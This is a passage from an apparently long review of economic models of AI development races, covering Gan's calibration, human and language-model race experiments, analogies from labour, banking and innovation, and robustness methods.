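The 69-month figure depends on compute doubling every six months for almost six years. By then a lab has nearly 2,900 times its original compute, so 0.06 percent of its compute is more than its entire initial stock. The common rule is also best only for the labs. Gan leaves out the public's losses from a catastrophe and the benefits to customers.

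If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the others slow by cutting their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab.

Ideal open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, would slow all labs to the common pace without a rule. No lab could get ahead, and because each lab's research would advance everyone's systems, each would take into account all the hazard it added. This is much more disclosure than in the earlier race models, where rivals learned how capable a developer was but not how to match it. Real releases come late and omit private research, which restores part of the incentive to race. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

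Comparing the two papers shows that how a delay is used matters a lot. Each policy below delays development by a year, and all the results assume that safety research is as productive as in the scenario.

| Use of the year | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Less capability research throughout, usual safety share | 47% |
| Pause at the start, usual safety share, compute growth stopped | 40% |
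| Pause at the start, with capability research compute moved to safety | 15% |
| All compute to safety for a year, then all spare compute | 2% |

A regulator therefore can't predict a delay's effect from its length alone, even within one model with one set of numbers.

### Inputs that change the answer

Gan also attributes 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule to the contest for the prize, averaged over the two orders in which the contest and the hazard externality can be removed. Removing the contest first cuts risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first cuts risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two forces strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to the prize.

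At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the average falls to 44 percent. Removing the contest alone would slow labs to 5.2 percent research, while making each lab count all the hazard it adds would slow them further, to 3.1 percent. At 75 percent risk, removing the contest slows labs more than making them count the hazard does. A regulator choosing between sharing the prize and imposing liability would therefore need to know the level of risk, even though the common rule is slower than the race at both levels.

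The model also can't be calibrated when the risk is too low. Gan chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs put exactly 50 percent of their compute into capability research. At that share, the hazard saved by a month of delay is proportional to total hazard. It is 0.083 when total hazard is 1.386, so it drops below 0.0075 when total hazard is below about 0.125, which corresponds to a probability of about 11.8 percent. Discounting and the hazard externality then push labs past 50 percent even without a contest, so no contest strength fits. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, for which the risk should be higher.

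The model also has no fit for takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months. A shorter period packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month at a given capability level is riskier and slowing down adds more exposure. At 50 percent research, learning adds about 0.11 to the value of a month whether the period lasts 9 or 18 months, but the exposure subtracted from that value is 0.026 for an 18-month period and 0.064 for a 9-month one. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength instead of refitting it, labs race at the maximum 95 percent when the period lasts 9 or 12 months. Published forecasts for this period have medians between 9 and 18 months, so the 13-month cutoff is within the plausible range.

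With no safety learning, the value of delay is negative at every research share in this scenario, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. Even if learning is still three-quarters as fast, racing labs go to the 95 percent limit and the risk reaches 89 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan calibrates the model mainly to judgments that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, made in a worked example about regulating American labs. Gan adds assumptions and solves for the remaining values.

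| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| 18-month takeoff, 75% risk at full speed | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| 40% risk if assessors estimate each company's danger and the government caps it | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Three companies; about a year before a rival catches up | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Treating the 40% outcome as a 12-month pause at the start | Gan's assumption |
| Half the full-speed hazard from states; three-quarters of it in the upper half of the capability range | Gan's assumption |
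| Compute doubling every six months; 50% for capability research and 5% for safety | Gan's assumption |
| Learning of 0.086 a month | Solved to turn 75% into 40% |
| Ceiling of 0.0492 a month | Set so that a lab obeying it finishes 12 months late |
| Strength of the contest | Solved so that racing labs choose 50% research |

To estimate the learning rate, researchers would need data on how safety work changes the frequency of failures. An estimate would come with a margin of error, and new data could contradict it. Calibration to a judgment works differently. Gan solves

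$$1.386\,e^{-12m}+\text{hazard during the pause}=0.511,$$

where 1.386 and 0.511 are the cumulative hazards that correspond to probabilities of 75 and 40 percent. The hazard during the pause is only about 0.018, and the solution is $m=0.086$. If the forecasters had said 60 percent instead of 40, the same equation would have given 0.037, and if they had said 25 percent it would have given 0.135. The model can reproduce any of these judgments, so a good fit is no evidence that the judgment is right.

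Part of the conclusion is also built into the calibration. Gan obtains the learning rate by assuming that a year's pause at the start cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent, so the simulation is not evidence that early pauses reduce risk. It can show what else follows if one accepts that assumption, such as how quickly the benefit of a pause disappears later in the takeoff period. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

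The two Gan papers also do not support each other independently, because they use the same equations for capability, safety knowledge and hazard, and the same learning rate. Both papers' results depend on that rate. At half the rate, no policy in *Risk Ceilings* can keep both promises, and Gan finds no equilibrium in *Prizes, Shared Hazard* in which all three labs choose the same research share.

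Bostrom's model is a somewhat better check because it treats launch risk as one-off, leaves out racing between labs and includes a different downside to waiting. Like Gan's model, though, its basic version assumes that safety improves at a steady rate while developers wait. If the rate depends on what researchers can do with each new generation of AI, both models would give the wrong value for a delay.

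## Evidence from experiments and from other industries

The calibrated simulations depend on judgments about how AI developers and their technology would behave. Researchers can check some of the behavioural assumptions by paying people to play a simplified race. They can also look at older industries, where economists have long tested theories that predict a turning point.

### People in an AI race

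*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants as rival companies, and 340 people completed the task. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in that round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. At the end, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

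Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The table shows expected earnings in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules. The last column shows the share of people's choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

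| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | One Unsafe choice against always Safe | Observed Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and that group chose Unsafe more often than the others.

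The payoffs suggest one reason why the increase from 60 to 90 percent made so little difference. The increase makes always choosing Unsafe a very bad strategy, but a single Unsafe choice adds little risk. It is also enough to beat a rival who never chooses Unsafe, because the smallest lead wins everything, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

The findings about rivals are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after the registered predictions had failed. The firmest finding is that people matched their rivals. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe.

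The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for a player who was one step further behind. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the odds implied by the same regression are about a fifth lower for a player who is one step further behind. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the race, so none of these estimates isolates cause and effect.

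### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game and compared the results with the human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

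The models also varied much less than the people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The people's races covered all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but more than half of its races fitted none of the patterns. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model could therefore match people's average behaviour and still misestimate how often a careful player meets a reckless one.

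A sharp threshold in a model may describe a consistent, calculating player better than a varied group of people. At its main settings, an evolutionary model of the kind Han and colleagues developed predicts 99 percent Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People showed nothing like this drop. The version of the model that best fits their choices has much weaker imitation and more random switching, which blur the threshold. Claude Opus 5 did change its play sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

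Telling a model to act as a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, whereas people's own taste for risk barely predicted how they played. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues audited a small model outside the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time.

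In larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. This looks like an inverted U, but adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt. Pham and colleagues treat all their behavioural results as exploratory.

### What these games can test

A race game can show how players respond to a rival's last move, to their own position and to a risk they bear themselves. Several theoretical results depend on these responses. For example, Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires each firm to race if the other does. The human players matched their rivals' moves, which makes that threat more believable.

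Neither experiment included a safety rule, so neither could show whether one would backfire. Players could not buy computing power, so the experiments did not test Jensen and colleagues' result about its price. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it. In most of the catastrophe models, a disaster harms everyone, so fear of a rival's disaster gives players a reason for restraint that was absent from these games.

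A cheap experiment could test whether safety floors backfire. Participants would play Laufer and colleagues' generalist and specialist with the equal-split payoffs, under floors of 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6 on the finished product. The theory predicts safety of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.6, so raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.45 would lower safety. At the middle floor, the generalist does no safety work and earns 0.225, while the specialist earns 0.0225. In ultimatum games, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse and leave both with nothing, people often reject offers below about a fifth. If specialists also refused such a small share, a generalist who expected this would keep investing in safety, and the dip would shrink or disappear.

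### Minimum wages and employers with market power

Outside AI, the minimum wage is the closest parallel to a safety floor that helps over one range and harms over another. Suppose that $n$ workers will take a job at a wage of $4+n$ dollars an hour, and that the $n$-th worker adds $22-n$ dollars an hour to output. A single employer hires six workers at \$10. A seventh would add only \$15 an hour but cost \$17, because everyone's wage would have to rise to \$11. With a minimum wage of \$13, the employer must pay each worker \$13 even if it hires fewer, so it hires nine. Raising the minimum further reduces hiring, and at \$16 the employer again hires six. Employment therefore follows an inverted U as the minimum rises. If many employers competed for these workers, however, the wage would already be \$13, and any higher minimum would reduce employment.

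The best supporting evidence comes from comparing markets. *Minimum Wage Employment Effects and Labor Market Concentration* (Azar, Huet-Vaughn and colleagues, 2023) studies large US general stores. Its estimates imply that a 10 percent higher minimum wage cuts employment by about 2 percent in the third of markets where hiring is least concentrated among a few employers, leaves it unchanged in the middle third and raises it by about 3.5 percent in the most concentrated third. The effect changes sign across markets, but the estimates do not show employment changing direction within one market as the minimum rises.

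Devereux and Studnicka (2024), in *Non-Monotonic Employment Effects by Market Structure and Minimum Wage Level*, looked for that turn in Ireland, which raised its minimum wage three years in a row. In the most concentrated markets, which account for about a tenth of workers, the 2018 increase of €0.30 added 4.4 hours to the working week of minimum-wage workers, relative to the comparison groups. The 2019 increase of €0.25 cut 1.5 hours, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 4.9 hours to a gain of 1.8. The Irish data therefore support the rising part of the curve but are too imprecise to confirm the falling part.

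There is contrary evidence about which markets give employers power. *City Size, Monopsony, and the Employment Effects of Minimum Wages* (Jha, Kala and colleagues, 2025) finds that concentration does not consistently predict how minimum wages affect restaurant jobs, and that how rarely workers change employers is a better predictor. In an average-sized city where restaurants replace departing workers at an average rate, a 10 percent higher minimum wage cuts restaurant employment by about 1.8 percent. Where that rate is one standard deviation lower, the cut is about 1 percent. In this study, employer power more often reduces job losses than produces job gains.

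The newest test comes from California, which raised its fast-food minimum wage from \$16 to \$20 in April 2024. Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, estimate that employment was about 3.5 percent lower after two years than it would otherwise have been. A Berkeley working paper reported by Fortune (2026) finds that weekly pay rose 11 percent with no loss of jobs. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's \$20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, tries 32 specifications, with estimates ranging from a 0.29 percent fall in employment to a 0.26 percent gain for each 1 percent rise in wages.

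Dube also puts the median employment effect of 27 state minimum wage increases since 2010 at a fall of 0.02 percent. A median so close to zero could mean that minimum wages have little effect on employment anywhere or, as Devereux and Studnicka argue, that gains in some markets cancel losses in others.

### Bank competition and failure

*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) derives a U-shaped relationship between competition and the risk of bank failure from two effects of lower loan rates. When banks compete, borrowers pay less interest, take fewer risks and default less often. But banks also earn less interest on the loans that are repaid, which is the income that covers losses on defaulted loans.

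Suppose that a bank with no capital of its own pays depositors no interest and loses 45 cents on each dollar of a defaulted loan. If it charges borrowers 5 percent interest, it can survive a default rate of up to 10 percent, but if it charges 2 percent, it can survive only up to 4.3 percent. The lower rate therefore makes the bank safer only if it reduces defaults enough. In the model, adding banks to a market with very few of them typically lowers the risk of failure, while adding more to a competitive market raises it. This U-shape disappears if all loans default together, because no loans are then repaid to cover the losses.

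Jiménez, Lopez and Saurina (2013), in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Risk-Taking?*, found support for a non-monotonic relation between competition and risk in Spain when they measured competition by market concentration. When they used banks' ability to charge above cost instead, the results for the loan market fit the older theory better, in which more competition means more risk. Tabak, Fazio and Cajueiro (2012) found the reverse of the predicted shape in ten Latin American countries between 2003 and 2008, with banks least stable at average levels of competition.

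Zigraiova and Havranek (2016), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, pooled 598 estimates from 31 studies and found that the average effect of competition on stability was close to zero. The estimates varied systematically with how researchers measured competition and stability.

A historical natural experiment gives clearer evidence about cause. In the nineteenth century, US law required \$100,000 of capital to found a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 people, and \$50,000 in a smaller one. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) compared towns on either side of that threshold. Where entry was easier, banks lent more, took more risk and failed more often. This fits the rising side of the U-shape and the older theory equally well.

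### Competition and innovation

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) predict that innovation follows an inverted U as competition increases. Firms that are level with their rivals innovate to escape competition, so more competition makes them innovate more. A firm that has fallen behind gains less from catching up if it would then face fierce competition, so more competition discourages it from innovating. As competition increases, industries spend more of their time with one firm ahead, and the discouraging effect dominates.

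"Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship" (Aghion et al., 2005) used patents from 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994 and found the predicted curve, with a peak where profit margins were about 5 percent. A later laboratory experiment by Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018) supported both parts of the mechanism, although competition discouraged laggards only when the game was short.

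Later studies give less support to the curve itself. Correa (2012) re-examined the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, with a positive relation between competition and innovation before it and none after. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation among US manufacturers and suggested that they were less evenly matched than British ones. In a 2019 review of innovation policy, Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams concluded that competition typically increases innovation, especially where there was little competition initially. The rising side of the curve thus has broad support, but researchers still dispute where the peak lies and whether most industries ever reach it.

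### Why a squared term is not enough

Researchers often test for a U-shape by fitting

$$y=a+bx+cx^2$$

and checking whether $c$ differs significantly from zero. This shows that the relation bends, but a relation can bend without turning.

Suppose that the true relation is $y=\ln x$, which always rises, but more and more slowly. If the data cover $x$ from 1 to 5, the best-fitting quadratic has a negative coefficient $c$ on $x^2$ and a peak at about 5.7, beyond the last observation. A researcher who reported only $c$ would conclude that the relation is an inverted U, even though $y$ rises throughout the data.

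*With or Without U?* (Lind and Mehlum, 2010) sets a stricter test for an inverted U, in which the fitted curve must slope significantly upwards at the lowest observed $x$ and significantly downwards at the highest. The example above correctly fails this test. But the test still assumes a quadratic form. If $x$ runs from 1 to 100, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at about 83 and then falls, so with enough data it passes the test even though the true relation never falls.

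*Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018) replaces the quadratic with a test that splits the data at a chosen point and fits a straight line to each part. The test finds a turn only if the two slopes have opposite signs and both are significant. In the logarithmic example both lines rise, so the test correctly finds no turn. The Irish minimum-wage results do not meet this standard, because only the upward change is clearly different from zero. Neither test shows that $x$ causes $y$.

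### Policies on one side of the turning point

A theory can also be right about the shape while every policy in use lies on one side of the turn. Berger, Herkenhoff and Mongey (2025), in *Minimum Wages, Efficiency and Welfare*, calibrate a model of the US economy in which employers have considerable power over wages. The minimum wage that does most to correct this is only \$7.35 to \$7.60 an hour, close to the federal minimum of \$7.25, and the gain is worth less than 0.2 percent of lifetime consumption. A minimum that removes one employer's power makes a less productive employer cut jobs, so the rising side is short and shallow for the economy as a whole. Data from states with much higher minimums would reveal little about it, even if the theory were true. (Berger and colleagues find that a minimum of \$11 is best once they count the benefit of shifting income towards poorer workers.)

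The same could happen with AI safety floors. In Laufer and colleagues' model, only floors below the level of safety developers already provide can backfire. If every government set its floor above that level, nobody would observe backfiring, and the theory would matter little for those governments.

The shape of the backfiring result also makes it hard to test. Safety drops suddenly when the floor starts to bind, then rises with the floor. Among markets with binding floors, stricter rules therefore always go with safer products, even in the range where products are less safe than they would be without a rule. A test for a U-shape across regulated markets could miss this harm, which shows up only in a comparison with the same market without a rule.

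### A field test of backfiring

A feasible test would start with a rule that sets a minimum safety level for specialists' finished products in one field, such as medical chatbots, and places no duty on the generalist. Before announcing the rule, the regulator would measure how safe existing products are, using tests that it keeps secret and repeats later. Without this baseline, nobody could tell whether the minimum was just below the existing level, where the theory predicts harm. The regulator would also collect figures on safety work by generalists and specialists, using a common definition so that firms could not relabel other spending as safety work.

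To show that the floor had backfired, the regulator would need test results for finished products as well as evidence of a cut in upstream safety spending. In the equal-split example, a floor of 0.6 reduces the generalist's investment from 0.25 to about 0.05, yet the product becomes safer because the specialist more than makes up the difference.

| Generalist's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Safety of finished product | Interpretation |
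|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Falls | Backfiring |
| Falls | Rises | Rises | Partial offsetting; the rule still helps |
| Unchanged | Rises | Rises | No upstream response |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | The floor probably does not bind |

Other causes could produce these changes too. Safety work might become cheaper, or a generalist might cut all its budgets. Legal or financial chatbots may be a poor comparison group, because the medical rule could affect them too if they share a base model. It would be better to compare generalists that earn a lot from medicine with those that earn little. The theory predicts larger cuts in the first group.

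The small number of generalists limits what this comparison can prove. With six generalists, three of them heavily involved in medicine, even the clearest result, in which those three made the three largest cuts, would occur by chance one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three firms out of six. Researchers could make the comparison more precise by also tracking safety work that serves a single field, such as testing a base model's medical answers, and comparing it with similar work for other fields at the same company.

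A more precise test of Laufer and colleagues' mechanism would compare jurisdictions whose rules are worded differently. Suppose one set a standard for the finished product and another required specialists to add a fixed amount of safety work. If generalists cut back on safety work equally in both, something other than the proposed mechanism would be responsible.

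## How robustness is tested and what a passed test shows

Until someone runs such field tests, most of the evidence about non-monotonic results comes from changing a model and checking whether its conclusion still holds. The weakest test changes one number at a time. Stronger tests change all the numbers together, then the functional forms, then who moves when and what the players know. The strongest compares models that different teams built from different starting points.

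### One number at a time

In the baseline of Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, removing the contest for the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing labs and a common rule. Changing one input at a time gives figures from 69 to 96 percent, so removing the contest closes most of the gap in each of these cases.

After most of these changes, Gan refits other numbers so that the model still hits its targets. Refitting can cancel the effect of the change, and an unchanged result is then not evidence of robustness. For example, changing the share of compute for safety leaves every result unchanged because Gan refits the learning rate at the new share. Similarly, racing labs face a 75 percent risk whether the takeoff period lasts 18 or 36 months if Gan refits the strength of the contest. If it stays fixed, the risk at 36 months is 66 percent.

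The result of a one-at-a-time test also depends on where the test starts. In the small model of firms that split resources between speed and safety, more resources lower the risk with two firms and raise it with five. The effect changes sign at three firms, so a tester who starts there and varies only the resources finds no effect on risk. Gan's baseline is also at a threshold, because the prize is worth exactly three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. When one of the three labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if that ratio is above three and speed up if it is below three.

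### All the numbers together

Modellers can instead draw every input at random from a plausible range and work out which inputs account for the variation in the output. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, do this for independent inputs. If $Y$ is the output, $X_i$ is one input and $X_{-i}$ stands for all the others, the first-order and total indices are

$$S_i=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y\mid X_i]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},\qquad T_i=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(E[Y\mid X_{-i}]\right)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

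$S_i$ is the share of the variance that the input explains alone. $T_i$ also includes the share it explains in combination with other inputs, so a gap between the two indicates an interaction.

Four of Gan's results make a small example. They give the share of compute that each of three labs puts into capability research.

| | Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | Each lab counts a third of it |
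|---|---|---|
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.06% | 0.33% |
| Speed affects the prize | 3.1% | 50% |

From the top left, changing how much hazard the labs count adds 0.27 percentage points to the research share, and introducing the contest adds about 3. A one-at-a-time test would therefore predict a share of about 3.4 percent with both changes, but the actual share is 50 percent.

If all four cells are equally likely, the row averages are 0.2 and 26.6 percent, which gives the contest a first-order index of 39 percent. The column averages are 1.6 and 25.2 percent, which gives the hazard share an index of 31 percent. The remaining 30 percent is the interaction, so the total indices are 69 percent for the contest and 61 percent for the hazard share.

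Sobol indices measure how much of the output's variance comes from each input or interaction, but they don't show whether a policy's effect changes sign. Suppose the toy rule of strength 0.2, whose effect on safety is $0.2(1-k)$, has a $k$ that is the product of two factors, each ranging from 0.4 to 1.2. If one factor rises from its middle value of 0.8 to 1.2 and the other stays at 0.8, $k=0.96$ and the rule still helps, but if both rise to 1.2, $k=1.44$ and it backfires. The interaction explains only 4 percent of the variance, yet the rule backfires in about 12 percent of all combinations, which a regulator would need to know.

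The number of runs in a test is a poor measure of how widely it varies a model's assumptions. All 49,686 of Laufer and colleagues' games, for example, use the same basic cost and revenue coefficients.

### Other equations and other rules of play

A structural test can change the rule that determines who wins in a model. For example, Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to keep to the common rule's pace would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, only the length of a lead matters, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 whether the race is short or long. Jensen and colleagues' compute model uses ratios of performance instead. If ratios of arrival times decided the prize in Gan's model, a month's lead would count for less in a longer race, and the pledge might be easier to keep.

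Suppose a lab's odds against a rival are the rival's arrival time divided by its own, raised to the power 1.35. At 18 months, this gives the same incentive to speed up as Gan's formula. At the common rule's pace of 69 months, the hazard reduction a lab would need to accept another month's delay falls from 0.083 to 0.027. But another month's delay at that pace reduces the hazard by only 0.0025, so each lab still speeds up and the conclusion holds.

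The backfiring result depends on the order of moves, because investing first lets the generalist leave work for the specialist. If both firms in the equal-split example choose their contributions at the same time, the generalist takes the specialist's contribution as given and always invests 0.25. The specialist adds 0.25, or more if the floor requires it, so safety never drops below 0.5. The sequential order is realistic, since companies do build base models before others adapt them. But backfiring also depends on the generalist's ability to commit to a low investment, which a long-term contract with safety terms might remove.

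Fewer papers test assumptions about what players know. Emery and colleagues observe that the other technology-race models they review treat each side's capabilities as common knowledge. They also cite work on contests that unfold over time, in which a laggard that can't see its rivals' progress tries harder than one that knows it is behind. Their own model can't produce this response because each state chooses its level of safety only once.

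Comparing independently built models can reveal that a result depends on an assumption nobody thought to vary, because such models differ in many assumptions at once. But separate teams sometimes choose the same equation. In both Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of states and Gan's model of labs, the odds of winning depend on the *difference* between rivals, measured in performance for states and in arrival dates for labs. Agreement between these two models would not show that a result holds under a different rule for deciding who wins.

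### When an ordering is enough

Sometimes a proof covers every functional form of a certain kind, and no further testing of forms is necessary. Shannon and Milgrom (1994), in *Monotone Comparative Statics*, derived the condition under which a decision-maker's best choice moves in one direction as a parameter rises. In the case of a single choice, it is the single-crossing condition. In words, if a higher action is at least as good as a lower one when the policy is weak, it must remain so when the policy is strict. If $f(a,t)$ is the payoff from action $a$ under a policy of strength $t$, then for every $a'>a$ and $t'>t$,

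$$f(a',t)\ge f(a,t)\ \Rightarrow\ f(a',t')\ge f(a,t'),$$

and the same must hold with strict inequalities on both sides.

Suppose that $a'$ is the best action at $t$. It is then at least as good as any lower action $a$, and by single crossing it still is at $t'$, so the decision-maker has no reason to choose a lower action. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, also proves the converse. If the best choice never falls as the policy gets stricter, whichever set of actions is available, then the payoffs must satisfy single crossing.

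Suppose a single developer chooses a safety level and pays $L$ if an accident happens. Low safety gives a profit before liability of 10 and a 30 percent chance of an accident, medium safety gives 6 and 20 percent, and high safety gives 5 and 5 percent.

| Liability, $L$ | Payoff, low safety | Payoff, medium safety | Payoff, high safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

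The developer jumps from low to high safety as liability rises and never chooses the middle level. The profits follow no convenient curve, but liability still can't reduce safety. If $\pi(a)$ is profit and $p(a)$ is the chance of an accident, the advantage of a higher level $a'$ over a lower level $a$ is

$$\pi(a')-\pi(a)+L\,[p(a)-p(a')].$$

The bracket is positive because more safety means fewer accidents, so the advantage grows with $L$ whatever the profits are. Liability therefore can't backfire in a model of this type unless the modeller adds something, such as a second firm that responds.

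The traditional method, which differentiates the conditions for an optimum, requires more assumptions. Sarver's example is a monopolist whose marginal cost falls. Proving that output rises by the traditional method requires a concave profit function, which usually means making unrealistic assumptions about demand. The ordering argument proves the same result without any assumption about demand.

*Comparing Optima* (Milgrom 1994) shows that in models where the best choice trades off benefits against costs, many conclusions that hold for a simple class of benefit functions also hold for general ones. For example, a conclusion about how a risk-averse investor's choice responds to a change holds for return functions of any shape if it holds for *every* linear one, but showing it for a single linear function is not enough.

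Related results cover whole models. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Comparing Equilibria*, extend the approach to equilibria, even where a model has several, and provide a formal way to identify which assumptions are critical to a conclusion. Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita (2006), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Models of Politics*, recommend these methods because researchers can test the resulting predictions with data that only rank outcomes. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita later co-wrote the model of the AGI race.)

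When a decision-maker makes several choices at once, a further condition is that raising one choice must not make raising another less attractive. *A Comment on “Monotone Comparative Statics”* (Amir and Rietzke, 2025) relaxes this condition for comparisons of just two regimes. In its example, a polluting monopolist chooses output and research spending under either an emissions tax or a research subsidy. If output and research reinforce each other when there is no policy, both are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax, even if they don't reinforce each other under either policy. This result suits a regulator comparing two specific proposals, but it doesn't rule out a dip in output or research at policies between them.

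### When the sizes matter

Ordering arguments often fail when two effects oppose each other. Quah and Strulovici point out in *Aggregating the single crossing property* that two payoffs can each satisfy single crossing while their sum does not. Suppose an extra safety test is worth 5 to a developer under a weak rule and 2 under a strict one, because the strict rule already prevents some accidents. The test is worth having in both cases, so single crossing holds. If the test costs 3, its net value falls from 2 to −1, and the developer drops it when the rule gets stricter. If it costs 1, the developer keeps it. Knowing that the test is valuable under both rules is therefore not enough to predict the developer's choice, which depends on the two values and the cost.

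Sarver proves more generally that a payoff minus a cost of $p$ per unit of action satisfies single crossing at every price $p$ only if the *size* of the advantage from a higher action never shrinks as the policy gets stricter. The liability example meets this stronger condition, but the testing example doesn't.

The generalist in the equal-split example meets neither condition. The table compares two of its options under a floor on the specialist.

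| Floor on the specialist | Payoff from investing nothing | Payoff from investing 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0 (the specialist leaves) | 0.238 |

As the floor gets stricter, the generalist's better option changes from investing to not investing at 0.375 and back to investing at 0.5. Single crossing allows only one change, so an ordering argument cannot be used to show that stricter floors always raise or always lower the generalist's investment. The two thresholds come from the costs and the revenue split.

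Gan's model contains a similar conflict. A higher learning rate means that each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the hazard ahead, but it also leaves less hazard to remove. As safety research becomes more productive, the benefit of a month's delay therefore first rises and then falls. A learning rate 10 percent above the baseline lowers that benefit by 2 percent at the racing pace and by 33 percent at the common rule's pace. A regulator can't tell whether better safety research makes labs more willing to wait without knowing the size of both effects.

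### Whether agreement is evidence

Philosophers disagree about whether a result that survives such tests is more likely to be true. The ecologist Richard Levins thought it was, writing in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model contains false simplifications, but on this view, if models with different simplifications give the same result, the simplifications are unlikely to be the reason.

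Michael Weisberg made the procedure more explicit in *Robustness Analysis* (2006). The modeller finds the structure that the agreeing models share, then states that the effect will follow if this structure is present and nothing interferes. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni argued that economists do something similar when they publish one variant of a model after another. Each variant replaces a false assumption made for convenience with a different one. If the conclusion holds across the variants, readers can be more confident that it comes from the mechanism they share.

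Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova replied in *Buyer Beware* (2011) that the variants are rarely independent. Modellers replace a few false assumptions and keep the rest, so every variant's result may depend on a false assumption they all share. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova think robustness analysis can help discover hypotheses about causes but doesn't confirm them.

Some invented probabilities show how shared assumptions weaken the evidence from models that agree. Suppose that an effect has a 50 percent chance of being real, and that a model always produces it if it is real and 20 percent of the time if it isn't. One model that produces the effect raises the probability to 83 percent. Three models that err independently raise it to 99 percent, but if the three always err together because they share an assumption, it stays at 83 percent. Now suppose that, if the effect isn't real, there is a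 5 percent chance that a shared assumption makes every model produce it, and that the models otherwise err independently. Three models then raise the probability to about 95 percent, and a hundred more would add less than one percentage point.

AI race models give the optimists one good example, which is that greater enmity raises risk whether or not luck plays a part. Emery and colleagues report that the effect is stronger when small leads are decisive and when the loser's precautions matter more. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the sudden jump from losing to winning in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It arises because a team that minds losing more will give up more safety to avoid it.

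But all of these models assume a prize for the winner and measure safety on a single scale. The prize is part of the mechanism, so having this assumption in common is harmless as long as the conclusion is limited to markets where being first brings an advantage. The assumption becomes a problem when someone uses the models to forecast a market where customers easily switch to a later product.

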